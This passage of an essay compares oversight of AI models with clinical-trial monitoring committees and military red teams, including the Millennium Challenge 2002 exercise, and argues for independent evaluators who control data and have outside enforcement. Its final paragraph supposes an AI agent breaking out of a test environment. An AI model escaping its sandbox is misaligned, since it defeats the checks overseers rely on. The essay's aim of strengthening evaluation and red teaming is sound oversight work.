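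Another condition is that only the committee sees the results by group. The sponsor has no rival analysis it could use to explain the deaths away, and its staff can't quietly prepare for a bad result. An AI developer can't be blind to its own model's results like this, and it usually knows more about the model than any evaluator. It could, however, let an outside body write and score some of the tests without showing them to the people who train the model. Trials also have a control group, and the closest substitute in AI is the previous model. OpenAI used this comparison when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

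The last condition is that other people can act if the sponsor doesn't. Hospital ethics committees can withdraw their approval of a trial, and regulators can halt it or later refuse to license the drug. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring committee was concerned that the company had used outdated data, and wrote to AstraZeneca and the US health agencies supporting the trial. One of the agencies made the concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76% that week. The difference was small, as it was in METR's dispute with Anthropic over whether "less than two" or "roughly two" better described the speed-up in Anthropic's research. But METR had to negotiate with the company over what it could publish, while the vaccine committee could take its complaint to a government agency.

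A company that saw 82 deaths against 51 might well stop the trial without a committee. In such a case, the committee matters mainly because it sees the difference months or years before the company would have. It is hard to know how often sponsors reject the committees' advice, because the recommendations are confidential. Still, these committees are the best evidence that a body can be effective without a veto, provided it controls the data and someone outside the company can enforce the standard. AI evaluators have recently gained better access to data, but they don't control it, and outside enforcement is still weak.

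### Why military red teams fail

In 2003 the Defense Science Board looked at red teams inside and outside the US military and concluded that few organisations used them well. It relied on examples and its members' experience, which don't show how common each failure was. Members who had served on red teams said they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective. Some teams lost their independence by trying to guess what the sponsor wanted. Others were too far from the decisions to influence them, or had so little contact with the planners that they became "just another sideline critic". A team could also lose the trust of decision-makers by leaking its findings.

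The remedies conflict. A red team that works closely with the planners learns more but more easily loses its independence, as with the physician who becomes friends with the engineers. The board's solution was for senior leaders to support the team, and for the team to be timely and keep its findings confidential. Confidentiality is harder to defend in AI, where the public may bear the risk and has few other sources of information. Publication terms agreed in advance, like those METR now has with Anthropic, let a reviewer inform the public without leaking.

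The Navy's programme for finding weaknesses in its missile submarines had stable funding and reported to a powerful official. Two less obvious advantages were that its staff could see the details of the submarines they were assessing and that the Navy's own submarine hunters could use the results. Having a second group of users probably makes a red team harder to close. The programme also moved from Soviet technology to terrorism and security in port as the threat changed. An AI red team could find a second group of users among the staff who build safeguards, and it will also need new subjects as models gain new abilities.

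The Defense Science Board warned that the organisations that most need red teams often have cultures hostile to them. Its advice was slow to take hold, and its later study on how to prepare for surprises again recommended better red teaming.

The US military's Millennium Challenge 2002 is a famous example of what can go wrong. The three-week exercise cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red force, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic surveillance, then attacked the American fleet with missiles and small boats. His attack sank 16 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

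The organisers refloated the fleet and continued. They had a reasonable argument for this, because thousands of troops were available for only a short time and the exercise had other things to test. But they then restricted the red force, for instance by ordering it to leave some air defences exposed, and Van Riper gave up command in protest. The organisers later acknowledged in their report that the restrictions had eventually scripted the ending and guaranteed an American victory.

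Van Riper had skill, resources and, at first, freedom to act, but he had no control over the rules after his attack succeeded. The exercise lacked a referee who didn't answer to the people running it and could make the first result stand. AI companies share the pressures that led to the restart, since they too have paid for the computing and announced a date. If an agent breaks out of a test environment, they may have good reason to repair it and run the remaining tests. The break-out should still count as a result, and the red team should write that part of the report to the executives.
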